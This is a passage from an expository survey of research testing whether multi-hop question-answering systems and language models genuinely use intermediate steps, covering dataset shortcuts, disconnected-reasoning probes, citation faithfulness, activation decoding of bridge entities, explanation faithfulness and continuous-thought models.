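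In the most common version of the task, a system receives these two gold paragraphs mixed with eight distractors, which a search program chose for their similarity to the question, and must output the answer and the supporting sentences. Yang and colleagues propose testing a model's explainability by comparing the supporting sentences it picks with the ones the workers marked. This measures step accuracy only loosely, because a set of sentences has no order and doesn't single out the bridge entity. According to *Locate Then Ask* (2022), another dataset, 2WikiMultihopQA, requires the same two outputs on questions of two to four hops.

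The first example in the HotpotQA paper shows how comparing a system's supporting facts with the gold ones can mislead. The question asks for the earlier band of a Mother Love Bone musician who died shortly before the group's album "Apple" came out. A system is meant to find his name, Andrew Wood, in a paragraph about Mother Love Bone, and then find his former band, Malfunkshun, in a paragraph about one of its albums. But the second paragraph describes Malfunkshun's singer as "later of Mother Love Bone" and mentions his death, so a system could answer from that paragraph alone. It could then select the sentences in the first paragraph that name Mother Love Bone, Wood or "Apple", and its supporting facts would match the gold ones exactly.

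### Questions that need only one paragraph

Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, built a model that couldn't combine paragraphs. It used BERT, an early language model, to read each of the ten paragraphs separately. For each paragraph, it proposed an answer and scored how likely the paragraph was to contain no answer. It then took its final answer from the paragraph with the lowest score. The model's F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping words, was 67.1. The best public leaderboard system the paper lists had an F1 of 69.8, on a separate test set.

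One question asks for the former name of the animal that a Congolese nature reserve was established to protect. The model is supposed to first find out that the reserve protects bonobos. But only one of the ten paragraphs is about an animal, and it gives the former name, pygmy chimpanzee, so the model can answer without using the information about the reserve.

People could take the same shortcuts. On 200 questions with a bridge entity, graduate students scored an F1 of 87.4 with all ten paragraphs and 82.1 when the researchers hid one of the two gold paragraphs. Min and colleagues sorted 100 such questions by hand and found that only 27 required both paragraphs. Another 35 were easy because the distractors were weak, as in the bonobo example, and 26 gave more detail than was needed to find the answer. But on questions that compare two things, such as which of two writers was born first,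 the model did little better than chance when both paragraphs were required.

The researchers tried stronger distractors as a remedy, selecting paragraphs that fooled their model. Its F1 fell to 46.8, but recovered to 60.1 after they retrained it with distractors of the same kind, even though it still did not combine any paragraphs.

### Testing the paragraphs separately

These results show that a system could answer many HotpotQA questions without making the hops, but not how often the systems designed for multi-hop inference did so. Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2020) developed a test for this that works on any model, in *Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?*. They call it disconnected reasoning when a model finds the supporting facts without using one to select or interpret the other.

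In their example, the answer is the country that became independent in the year the Cold War began. One paragraph dates the start of the Cold War to 1947, and another dates India's independence to the same year. The probe asks the question twice, each time with one of these paragraphs missing, so the model never sees both together. It then combines the two outputs mechanically, by taking the answer with the higher confidence and pooling the supporting paragraphs. With made-up confidences, the result might be:

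| | Answer | Confidence | Supporting paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold War paragraph removed | India | 0.8 | India's independence |
| India paragraph removed | Another country | 0.3 | Start of the Cold War |
| Combined | India | | Both |

The combined output is completely correct, although the model had no chance to compare the dates. If the model also answers the original question correctly, that success counts as disconnected reasoning. In general, the score credited to disconnected reasoning on each question is the lower of the model's scores on the original and the probe.

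XLNet, a strong language model at the time, had an answer F1 of 71.9 on HotpotQA, but only 17.5 points remained after Trivedi and colleagues subtracted what disconnected reasoning could achieve. About as many points remained for a much simpler and older network. When they scored answers and supporting paragraphs together, XLNet beat the older network by 14 points, but only three of those points came from combining facts.

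The probe probably overstates the problem somewhat. The model has to give an answer even when a paragraph is missing, so one that normally compares the dates might still answer India if no other country in the text became independent. A model might also have learned in training when the Cold War began, and Trivedi and colleagues acknowledge that the probe unfairly penalises this. Because a model can have more than one way to reach an answer, one that succeeds without a paragraph may still have used it when it was there.

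The findings on supporting facts are stronger evidence against the idea that these facts explain an answer. An XLNet model trained on the probe itself produced combined output with an F1 of 91.2 for supporting paragraphs and 75.7 for supporting sentences. A system can therefore identify nearly all the supporting paragraphs without receiving both paragraphs for a question together.

One way to discourage disconnected reasoning is to include questions with a missing paragraph and require the model to identify them as unanswerable. With this change, the answer F1 that XLNet could reach through such reasoning fell from 59.8 to 40.7.

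### Asking for each part

Tang, Ng and Tung (2020), in *Do Multi-Hop Question Answering Systems Know How to Answer...*, tested systems directly on the intermediate fact. They split each of 1,000 HotpotQA questions into two sub-questions, checked these by hand, and gave them separately to three leading systems. One system correctly answered 1999 when asked when Guns N' Roses performed a promo for a film with Arnold Schwarzenegger as a former New York police detective. When asked which film it was, the same system answered *True Lies* instead of *End of Days*.

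The table gives the percentage of all 1,000 questions in each category, counting only exact matches.

| | DFGN | DecompRC | CogQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole question correct | 58.1 | 63.1 | 53.2 |
| … and both parts correct | 23.0 | 31.3 | 26.7 |
| … but first part wrong | 17.9 | 19.1 | 17.8 |
| … but second part wrong | 9.7 | 7.2 | 5.8 |
| … but both parts wrong | 7.5 | 5.5 | 2.9 |

Between 50% and 60% of the correct answers came from systems that failed at least one part. Under a more lenient standard that accepts answers such as "1986 to 2013" for "from 1986 to 2013", the range is 38% to 49%.

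Tang and colleagues conclude that the systems weren't following the intended steps. That fits the cases where only the first part was wrong, since a system can find "1999" near "Guns N' Roses" without identifying the film. But skipping a hop can't explain why the systems got the second part wrong for 16% to 30% of the questions they had answered correctly. The second part names the bridge entity and has the same answer as the whole question, so it should be easier. The systems were probably sensitive to changes in wording, which may also account for some of the failures on the first part.

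This experiment, like those of Min and Trivedi, used systems that are now far out of date, so its percentages are weak evidence about current models. The test is still useful, but it measures whether a system can produce the intermediate fact when asked, not whether the system used that fact to answer the original question.

### Building questions from their steps

HotpotQA's workers started with two paragraphs and tried to write a question that needed both. To address the shortcuts, *MuSiQue* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2021) instead joined pairs of existing single-hop questions in which the answer to one appeared in the other. For example, the answer to "Who was the first President of Namibia?" is Sam Nujoma, and his name appears in "Who succeeded Sam Nujoma?" Together they become "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?", which has the answer Hifikepunye Pohamba.

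Before joining two questions, the researchers tested whether answering the second required the first. They deleted the bridge entity from the second question, as in "Who succeeded ___?", and gave it to trained models along with the gold paragraph and nine distractors. If the models could still find the answer, Pohamba, the pair was usually discarded. Only 26.5% of the second questions passed. The first question also had to be hard to answer without its paragraph, so that a model couldn't rely on memory.

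Two further measures made guessing harder. The training questions shared no single-hop questions, intermediate answers or supporting paragraphs with the test questions. The distractors were supporting paragraphs from other questions, so a model couldn't recognise the right paragraphs by their style. The dataset has 24,814 questions of two to four hops, each with 20 paragraphs.

The table compares answer F1 on three datasets. The last row is the score a strong model can reach through disconnected reasoning after training on the probe.

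| | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 84.5 | 83.2 | 78.0 |
| Model that reads one paragraph | 64.8 | 60.1 | 32.0 |
| Model without the question | 18.4 | 50.1 | 3.4 |
| Model without the paragraphs | 19.6 | 27.0 | 4.6 |
| Disconnected reasoning | 68.8 | 63.4 | 37.8 |

All the shortcuts are much less effective on MuSiQue, but they still work on many questions. Given all the paragraphs, the type of model used for the last row scored only 47.3 on MuSiQue, so disconnected reasoning could in principle produce most of that score. Such a filter removes only the shortcuts that its models can use. When Trivedi and colleagues repeated their filter with models trained on the finished dataset, it would have rejected another 21% of the second questions.

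Separating training from test questions mattered even more than the filter. With an ordinary random split, the model that reads one paragraph scored 85.1, and a model that was not given the question scored 69.5. A stricter version of MuSiQue pairs each question with an unanswerable copy, made by removing the answer to one of its steps from the paragraphs. A model gets credit only if it identifies which copy is answerable. This requirement lowers the one-paragraph model's score on the test set from 35.7 to 2.3.

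Unlike HotpotQA, MuSiQue also includes a gold answer for every step. Researchers can therefore check whether a system found Sam Nujoma, not just whether it picked the paragraph about him. *BRIDGE* (Xiang, Han and Ding, 2026) provides similar step annotations for long scientific papers, where the evidence may be in text, tables or figures.

### Writing the path with the answer

Ramesh, Sreedhar and Hu (2023), in *Single Sequence Prediction over Reasoning Graphs for Multi-hop QA*, trained a model, SeqGraph, to write its evidence before its answer. For HotpotQA, it writes a passage's title and the numbers of the relevant sentences, does the same for a second passage, and then writes the answer. An earlier system, Path-FiD, does this too. SeqGraph adds a graph of the hyperlinks between passages, so that a name in one passage can carry information from the article it links to.

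On MuSiQue, the larger version of SeqGraph answered 46.0% of questions exactly right, compared with 42.3% for Path-FiD and 36.0% for a similar model that writes only the answer. SeqGraph named exactly the right supporting passages for 65.1% of the questions, so it often identified the correct evidence but gave a wrong answer.

Ramesh and colleagues measure "faithfulness" by how often the model's answer appears in the passages or sentences it cited, how often the correct answer appears there, and how often the model's answer appears in the gold passages or sentences. SeqGraph scored 0.5 to 1.5 points higher than Path-FiD on these measures.

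One of their examples shows how such a score can miss errors. The question asks which creature of American folklore gained notoriety in 1964. The gold path goes from Bigfoot to the Dewey Lake Monster, which is the answer. Path-FiD answered correctly but cited a path from Chessie, a sea monster, to the Dewey Lake Monster. SeqGraph cited the two gold passages but answered "Bigfoot". Both outputs pass all three checks at the passage level, despite Path-FiD's wrong path and SeqGraph's wrong answer.

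The checks can't detect Path-FiD's mistake because a path passes if any passage on it contains the answer. The first passage usually doesn't contain the final answer, so a model could replace it with anything and still pass. Even the last passage could be irrelevant to how the model found the answer. SeqGraph can draw on all the passages while it writes, including those it didn't cite, so it could reach an answer by a shortcut and cite a passage that contains it. A better test of whether the path affects the answer would be to replace a title after the model has written it, then let the model continue to the answer.

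Ramesh and colleagues also ran the more informative probe for disconnected reasoning. Among the smaller versions, the model that writes only the answer had a probe F1 of 51.1, Path-FiD had 45.5 and SeqGraph had 44.7. Training a model to write a path therefore seems to reduce disconnected reasoning, though a great deal of it remains possible. Path-FiD achieved most of the reduction without SeqGraph's hyperlinks.

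Finding an answer in a passage isn't reliable evidence that the passage supports it. Mo, Mo and Zhu (2026), in *Diagnosing the Fact-Grounding Gap in Multi-Hop Question Answering*, had GPT-4.1-mini search for documents one step at a time on MuSiQue. The retrieved text contained the gold intermediate answer for 59.8% of the steps, but a language model acting as judge rated the text sufficient to answer the step for only 49.1%. The judge agreed with human annotators on 92% of a sample and was usually stricter when they differed, so the true gap may be smaller.

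They also report that for 27.3% of steps, the judge couldn't find the fact even though the system had retrieved the gold passage. When they matched each step to its own gold passage, however, the share fell to 9% (598 of about 6,400 steps). MuSiQue is built so that the answer occurs in that passage, so the judge may also have been too strict in some of these cases.

### Citations and the documents behind an answer

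Many systems now retrieve documents, pass them to a language model and have it cite them. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) calls a citation faithful only if the answer causally depends on the cited document. A model that can name the capital of Germany without the documents can write the answer first and then cite a document that supports it. That citation is correct but not faithful, because the answer did not depend on the document.

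Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, tested how easily a model's citations can be changed. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. They then copied four words of its answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", into the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary instead, although the article about Ledger was still available.

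This happened for 9% to 15% of claims on three datasets based on Wikipedia and for 3% on a dataset of web pages. Three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same model by rewarding correct answers did no better overall. The test used a fixed set of passages and mostly ordinary factual questions, not a multi-hop benchmark. It shows that matching words can determine which passage the model cites, but it does not show which passage the answer depended on before or after the change.

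Hiding passages tests more directly whether a model uses them. *OmniTrace* (2026) compares the passages that a model cites with the same number of passages identified by tracing the model's computation as it writes. For one model working with documents, hiding the traced passages did 1.7 times as much damage as hiding the cited ones. Results varied between models, and for another model, hiding the passages it quoted did more damage than hiding the traced ones.

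In *ProvenAI*, Faizan and Alharthi (2026) measure answers, citations and influence separately on HotpotQA. A small language model answered 53.5% of 7,405 questions correctly, and its citations had an average F1 of 71.6 against the gold articles. They measured influence only for individual examples, by removing one document at a time and checking how much the answer's wording and the citations changed. In one example, a cited document had little influence and seven uncited ones appeared to have more. However, the method sets its threshold for influence near the median, so it almost always labels about half of the documents influential. It also counts a change of wording as influence even if the answer means the same.

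Removing all the documents takes less work but is less precise. *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA* (2026) reports that accuracy on MuSiQue fell to nearly zero without them, and takes this as confirmation that the models rely on the documents rather than on memory. But most of the models responded "Unanswerable", and a model may decline to answer without documents even if it could answer from memory. The result also can't show whether a model used every document on the path.

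*Bridge Evidence* (Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee, 2026) tested individual documents on a larger scale. It ran a search agent on 1,000 HotpotQA questions, deleted each document the agent had read, one at a time, and replayed the search from that point. One question asks for the political party of Hawaii's sixth governor. The agent first found a passage that identifies the governor as Linda Lingle but doesn't mention her party. No one could answer the question from that passage alone, but it gave the agent the name it needed for its next search. A test that looks for the final answer in the cited text would miss such passages.

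Across 23,322 documents, how much a document alone helped a model answer the question had almost no correlation (−0.03) with how much removing it harmed the search. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues classify 35.7% of the documents as bridge evidence, meaning that they didn't help alone but removing them did harm. That is about eight documents per question, but HotpotQA's questions have only two gold paragraphs each, so many of these documents can't have supplied a necessary step. The measure of harm counts extra searches and poorer search results as well as worse answers, and deleting any text can change what an agent does next.

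The researchers offer some evidence that the agent uses names from the documents it retrieves to form its next search. Names whose presence distinguished relevant documents from irrelevant ones appeared in the next search 6.1% of the time, compared with 1.5% for names found only in irrelevant documents. Changing the governor's name in the first document would test this more directly, because an agent that relied on the document should then search for the new person's party.

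## Language models: decoding the unstated middle entity

When a search agent looks up Hawaii's sixth governor, her name appears in a document it retrieves. A language model can answer the same kind of question from memory in a single word, without writing the bridge entity. For example, it can complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin" and never write "Texas". To find out whether the model used Texas as an intermediate step, researchers have to look for a representation of Texas in its activations.

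Today's language models are transformers, which turn each token of the prompt into a vector and update these vectors in a series of layers, often 32 in smaller models and 80 in some larger ones. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information from earlier positions in the text to later ones, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position separately. Below, "activation" means the vector at one position after one layer. The model predicts the next token from the last layer's activation at the final position.

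### Three ways to read an activation

The logit lens, which a blogger called nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, reuses the model's own last step. To choose a token, a model multiplies its final activation by a matrix $W_U$, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The logit lens does the same with the activation $x^l$ from an earlier layer $l$:

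$$p^l=\mathrm{softmax}\left(\mathrm{LayerNorm}(x^l)\,W_U\right)$$

LayerNorm is a rescaling that the model also applies before its real output. If "Texas" gets a high probability at the word "Dallas", the activation there contains something that points to Texas.

The lens reads single tokens, but many names span several. In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) score an entity by the log probability of its first token, which wouldn't distinguish San Antonio from San Diego. The lens can also miss an entity such as Texas if early layers encode it in a different format from the last layer.

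A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to name the bridge entity from an activation. It can adapt to whatever format a layer uses, but it needs labelled examples, and it can learn the hop itself from them. For example, a probe could detect "Dallas" in the activation and learn from the labels that Dallas goes with Texas, in which case the hop would take place in the probe rather than in the model.

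Patchscopes, a method from 2024, has the model describe an activation in words. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) apply it by first running the model on the question and recording the activation at a word such as "Dallas". They then run the model on an unrelated prompt that gives short descriptions of Syria, Leonardo DiCaprio and Samsung and ends with the placeholder "x". At some layer, they replace the activation of "x" with the recorded one and let the model continue writing. If it writes about Texas, they count Texas as decoded.

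This method needs no labels and can handle long names, but the model keeps computing after the replacement. Suppose the recorded activation represents only "the state containing Dallas". If researchers insert it at an early layer, the remaining layers could work out Texas during the test. Biran and colleagues argue that if the model can extract the entity during the test, it can probably also do so while answering the question. That is reasonable, but it doesn't show that the model extracted the entity when it answered.

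### Evidence for each hop

Even if "Texas" can be decoded perfectly from the activation at "Dallas", that doesn't show that the model depends on this information to answer with the state's capital. The activation probably contains information about Texas in any sentence, including one about the city's mayor. Yang and colleagues compared the reading with readings from other prompts, and also changed the activation to see what happened to the answer.

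"Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?" used 45,595 two-hop prompts of 52 types, such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the bridge entity is Stevie Wonder. The paper tested the first hop by checking whether Stevie Wonder's logit-lens score was higher with this prompt than with one about the singer of "Thriller" or a plagiarist of "Superstition". It tested the second hop by computing which small change to the activation would raise his score fastest, then checking whether a change in that direction brought the model's predictions closer to those for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is".

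The table shows how often each test succeeded in the best layer of three LLaMA-2 models, as a percentage of prompts. Chance is 50%.

| | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hop, different entity | 71 | 72 | 78 |
| First hop, different relation | 63 | 64 | 76 |
| Second hop | 64 | 65 | 61 |

Larger models did better on the first hop but not on the second. The percentages count only the direction of each change, so a tiny improvement counts as much as a large one. They can also make the effect look more common than it is. If the model used the second hop on a share $u$ of the prompts and the rest were equally likely to go either way, the success rate would be $u+(1-u)/2$, and a rate of 64% would mean that $u$ is 28%.

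For the smallest model, up to 46% of prompts passed both tests, compared with 25% by chance. Yang and colleagues treat this as moderate evidence of latent multi-hop reasoning. But if the tests were unrelated, their separate success rates of 71% and 64% would still mean that about 45% of prompts passed both. For a different relation, the expected figure is 40% and the observed figure is 38%. These totals are therefore no evidence that the two hops tend to occur on the same prompts.

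The 71% also comes from layer 31, the last layer of that model. No later layer uses the activation at that position, so recalling Stevie Wonder there can't contribute to the answer. His name may score highly just because a name often follows a description, as in "the singer of 'Superstition', Stevie Wonder". The 63% for a different relation is better evidence in this respect, because it comes from layer 20.

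Results varied widely by question type. On prompts that describe a country by its national anthem and ask for its president, the 70B model passed the different-entity version of the first-hop test every time and the second-hop test 82% of the time. For up to 12 of the 52 types, more than 64% of prompts passed both tests. Two independent success rates of 80% would give a joint rate of 64%.

Large differences remained in Socrates, a follow-up dataset that excludes questions a model could answer through shortcuts. The best models could usually combine two facts when the bridge entity was a country but rarely when it was a year, as in a question about where the Summer Olympics took place in the year Scarlett Johansson was born.

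### Bridge entities that arrive too late

For each of six language models, Biran and colleagues compared questions the model answered correctly with questions it got wrong although it could answer each hop separately. They drew these from 82,020 questions built from Wikidata, such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", after removing those a model could answer from "The spouse of the performer is" or "The spouse of Imagine is".

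The first two numeric columns give the share of questions where Patchscopes found the bridge entity at the end of the source entity's name ("Imagine"), with the average layer where it first appeared. The last two columns are about a repair described below.

| Model | Bridge found, right answers | Bridge found, wrong answers | Repaired at "Imagine" | Repaired at final token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
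| LLaMA 2 7B | 56% (8.9) | 41% (9.1) | 41% | 42% |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 49% (7.7) | 48% (7.4) | 32% | 36% |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 46% (8.9) | 46% (11.9) | 39% | 47% |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 63% (27.1) | 57% (29.2) | 57% | 58% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 75% (5.4) | 78% (4.9) | 66% | 56% |
| Pythia 12B | 73% (5.0) | 61% (6.3) | 63% | 62% |

By this measure, the models often had John Lennon available but still failed to name Yoko Ono. According to the survey *Opening the Black Box* (2026), other work on LLaMA-2 also found that models reliably recall the bridge entity but often fail to use it.

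Some of these detections may be due to chance. For each activation, the researchers tried every layer of the second prompt and generated three texts per layer. In a 32-layer model, this produces about 3,000 texts per question, and a single mention of Lennon in any of them counted as a detection. Counting how often another musician's name appeared would show how many detections to discount.

In every model, the bridge entity on average first appeared at "Imagine" in an earlier layer than the answer first appeared at the final position. Biran and colleagues infer that the model completes the first hop before the second. They also found that blocking attention between these two positions often changed the answer. But the activation at "Imagine" contains information about the song as well as its performer, so blocking attention to it would also disable a shortcut from the song to Yoko Ono.

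They attribute the failures to the model identifying Lennon too late. If only the early layers store his wife's name, a model that identifies Lennon after those layers can't look up her name. The timing clearly supports this in LLaMA 3 8B, where the bridge entity appeared three layers later in failures than in successes. In LLaMA 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B, however, it appeared slightly earlier in failures.

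To test the explanation, Biran and colleagues took an activation from a later layer, inserted it at the same position in an earlier layer, and ran the rest of the model again. This "back-patching" gives the model a second pass through the same layers. It corrected 32% to 66% of the wrong answers.

These are upper limits, because a question counts as repaired if any pair of layers produces the right answer, and a 32-layer model has 496 pairs. Some successes may be luck, which the researchers could have measured by checking how often at least one pair produced a particular wrong answer. In all four LLaMA models, back-patching also worked better at the final token than at "Imagine", which suggests that many of the errors arise after the model has identified Lennon.

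Smaller models trained from scratch give cleaner evidence on timing. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) applies the logit lens to one such model and finds that the transition between hops occurs at layer 5. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026) adds an intervention, corrupting the first half of the question, restoring the original activation at a single layer, and measuring how much of the answer comes back. On familiar combinations of facts, the bridge entity becomes decodable around layer 5, and activations there affect the answer. On unfamiliar combinations, the bridge entity is decodable only from layer 7 onwards, and the final answer never becomes decodable.

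### Answers that appear before the bridge

Longer questions fit the step-by-step account less well. *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applied Patchscopes to questions of up to four hops that the models answered correctly. On two-hop questions, Llama 3 8B followed the expected order, with the bridge entity appearing at the source entity's name around layer 4.6 and the answer appearing at the final position around layer 10.1. On four-hop questions, the answer appeared around layer 4.2, before the first bridge entity at layer 5.6.

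Liu and colleagues propose that early layers recall many entities associated with the words of the question, including the answer, and that later attention layers select among them. They tested this by replacing single activations with noisy versions and measuring how much the probability of the right answer fell. The early recall affected the answer, more strongly in weaker models and on longer questions.

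They acknowledge that texts generated from early activations are noisy and can mention a relevant entity by accident. Their filters remove some of this noise, and the reversed order on Llama's four-hop questions remains after filtering. If the reversed order is real, listing the decoded entities in the order of the question would look like a chain of reasoning even when the model had the answer before it resolved the first hop.

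### Swapping Texas for California

A more convincing test is to replace the bridge entity and check whether the model gives the predicted new answer. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) did this with the Dallas question and Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic. The researchers built a replacement model that approximates the original's MLPs with 30 million features. Each feature is active only occasionally and often has a recognisable meaning, such as Texas or the instruction to name a capital. They then traced which features influenced which others.

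The trace showed both a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin and a direct connection from Dallas to Austin. To check the path in the original model, the researchers suppressed the Dallas features. The Texas features weakened, the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and the model answered with other state capitals. Next, they suppressed the Texas features and activated California features found with a similar question about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento".

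This is strong evidence that the model's internal representation of Texas can determine the answer, because the new answer is the one the explanation predicts. It doesn't show how much the model normally relies on that representation, since the direct connection was still there. A stronger intervention can also change the answer when the model relies more on the shortcut. In the mixed version of Ana's model, setting Dan's score to 1 would change the answer only if the shortcut's share were below half, while setting it to 2 would change the answer for any share below two thirds. Lindsey and colleagues pushed suppressed features below zero, and needed stronger injections when the replacement wasn't a US state.

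The example was also selected. The researchers report that their method gives satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they try, and they describe the cases they published as a biased sample of successes.

*When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* (2026) runs a similar test on many questions. A looped transformer passes its activations through the same layers several times, so facts stored in those layers can be used again for later hops. The study uses probes to find the bridge entities in chains of ten hops, then replaces one with the entity from another chain that has the same remaining relations. By the fifth loop, the answer matched the altered chain in 77.3% to 97.9% of cases.

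In a control from the same study, the replacement came from a chain that reached the same entity through different relations, and at least 99.57% of answers stayed the same. The answer therefore depended on the entity and hardly at all on how the model had reached it. This result applies to one model trained for this task, and results may be less consistent in language models trained on ordinary text.

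### A bridge in the wrong form

An activation can clearly represent a middle entity, such as Texas, and still be useless for the second hop. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) takes the activation in which a small model has completed the first hop and substitutes it for the middle entity's name in a one-hop question. If the activation were equivalent to the name, the model would produce the answer, but it never did so on combinations absent from training.

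The likely reason is that a model represents an entity differently when it is about to write the name than when it has just read it. The logit lens detects the form that leads to writing "Texas", but the second hop may need the form that comes from reading it. To address this, the study adds training examples in which each entity maps to itself.

*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) finds a similar mismatch in language models fine-tuned on new facts. Suppose a model learns that someone has become a citizen of a different country. It can name the new country when asked, but still give the old country's capital when asked for the capital of the country where the person is a citizen.

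The study records the original model's activation after it processes the new country's name in a neutral sentence, then inserts that activation at the end of the description "the country of citizenship of [person]". On 213 questions with this problem, the insertion raised scores on Qwen2.5 from 0.21–0.28 to about 0.55. Scores reached 0.35–0.45 on Llama-3 and 0.45–0.51 on Qwen3. Inserting the activation for the old country or an unrelated one gave scores of at most 0.20.

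The comparison with unrelated entities suggests that disturbance alone does not explain the improvement. The study concludes that the second hop is intact and only its bridge is wrong, but this seems too strong because about half of the questions or more still fail. The result also suggests that asking a model for the intermediate fact can mislead anyone checking its reasoning, since the model would give the new country even though it had used the old one.

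### Newer models without written steps

Most of the models in these experiments are old or small, and direct evidence about larger, more recent ones comes mainly from their answers. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, asked models questions such as which element's atomic number equals the age at which Tesla died, and required an immediate answer. The two facts are unrelated enough that the models are unlikely to have memorised a connection, and always giving the most common answer would succeed less than 5% of the time.

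| | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

No model did much better than chance on four hops. Greenblatt couldn't switch off Gemini's written reasoning and used a workaround, so there is a small chance that some of Gemini's answers involved hidden text. Even so, the results suggest that the weak second hop in LLaMA-2 is a poor guide to later models.

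The scores for Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro include a boost from filler text, the numbers from 1 to 300, placed after the question. Without the filler, Gemini's accuracy was 46% on two-hop questions and 18% on three-hop questions. Filler gives the model more positions to compute at but no more layers in sequence, so a shortage of layers can't be the only limit. The boost also shows that text can help a model reach an answer without revealing anything about the steps.

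Greenblatt used real facts because models handle invented ones differently. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) fine-tuned models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on invented facts, so the models could not have memorised the answers. They failed to combine two invented facts but could succeed when one was real.

### The entity a model names and the entity inside it

A model asked to explain the answer "Austin" will probably mention Texas. *NeuroFaith* (Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues, 2026) tests such explanations against the model's activations. The model answers a two-hop question and is then prompted with "Give me a simple explanation of your answer." Another language model extracts the bridge entity from the explanation. *NeuroFaith* then uses Patchscopes to look for that entity at the end of the source entity's name, in seven of the model's earlier layers. If the bridge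 entity is found in any of these layers, the explanation counts as faithful.

Bhan and colleagues also search for the correct bridge entity, which gives five patterns for right answers and five for wrong ones. The table shows each pattern's label and the results for Gemma 2 27B, the largest of the four models, on 1,500 right and 1,500 wrong answers to questions from Biran and colleagues' dataset.

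| Entity in the explanation | Found inside the model | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Yes | Reliable oracle, 62.4% | Second-hop failure, 43.1% |
| Correct | No | Explainer parrot, 15.3% | Explanation-prediction association, 12.5% |
| Incorrect | Yes | Alternative pathway, 6.4% | First-hop failure, 17.1% |
| Incorrect | No, but the correct one was | Deceptiveness or hallucination, 3.1% | Internal-external mismatch, 4.4% |
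| Incorrect | No, nor was the correct one | Shortcut learning, 12.8% | Complete failure, 22.8% |

In one example, the model answered correctly and its explanation named the linguist Morris Halle, but the entity decoded from inside the model was Noam Chomsky. Among correct answers, the share in the top row grew with model size, from 40.3% for Gemma 2 2B to 62.4% for the 27B model.

Across the four models, Patchscopes found the correct bridge entity for only 48% to 65% of right answers. Bhan and colleagues suggest that the models reached the other answers through shortcuts or alternative routes. That is probably true of some, but Patchscopes also misses entities that are present. When Biran and colleagues used it to look for the answer at the final position on questions the models had answered correctly, it found the answer in only 71% to 86% of cases, although the models produced their answers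 from that position.

A similar miss rate would explain the whole "explainer parrot" category for the 27B model. Patchscopes failed to find the bridge entity in about 20% of the cases where the model answered correctly and its explanation named the correct entity. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different models, layers and prompts, but it leaves little reason to conclude that these explanations were unfaithful.

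On Socrates, the dataset without shortcuts, the gap was much wider. Gemma 2 27B answered 3.4% of the questions correctly. Its explanations for those answers named the correct bridge entity 72.8% of the time, but Patchscopes found it in only 36.4% of cases. If the dataset excludes shortcuts, the model should have needed the bridge entity, so either Patchscopes often missed it or many of the correct answers were lucky guesses, which is possible when so few are correct.

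The opposite error is harder to detect: an answer that came entirely from a shortcut could land in the "reliable oracle" category. The activation at "Dallas" may contain Texas whether or not the model uses it, and a model that has just answered "Austin" can easily infer Texas when explaining that answer. In 43.1% of the wrong answers, the correct bridge entity was both in the explanation and inside the model, so its presence doesn't show that the model used it to reach the answer.

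Bhan and colleagues also trained a classifier on activations to predict which explanations would count as faithful, and used it to adjust the model during generation. This turned 8% to 11% of the unfaithful explanations into faithful ones. However, they judged faithfulness using Patchscopes, so the adjustment may only have made the model name entities that Patchscopes can detect.

The same study did test influence on a different task, news classification. After a model explained why it assigned an article to a category, the researchers subtracted each concept mentioned in the explanation from the model's activations and measured the change in the category's probability. For correctly classified articles, between 55% and 96% of the concepts had an effect, depending on the model. The corresponding test for two-hop questions would be to subtract Texas and check whether "Austin" becomes less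 likely.

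## Continuous thought vectors: steps never put into words

The language models in the previous section had to combine their facts in a single pass. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) introduced Coconut, which lets a language model make several passes before it answers, without writing any words in between. A user sees only the question and the answer, so anyone who wants to know the steps has to decode them from vectors.

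### Replacing sentences with vectors

When a language model writes out its reasoning, each pass produces a vector $h_t$, which the model uses to choose a word. The next pass takes that word's vector, $e(x_{t+1})$, as its input. Coconut skips the word and uses $h_t$ as the next input. Hao and colleagues call these recycled vectors continuous thoughts. Choosing a word discards the information in $h_t$ about the other candidates, which recycling the vector can preserve.

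The model first learns to write out every reasoning step. For a question about whether Tom is a lempus or a scrompus, the gold steps are "Tom is a terpus", "Every terpus is a brimpus" and "Every brimpus is a lempus". In the next stage, a thought vector replaces the first step, and the model learns to write the other two and the answer. After three such stages, only thought vectors come before the answer. The loss covers only the remaining words, so no label specifies what a thought vector should contain, but the gold steps still guide most of the training.

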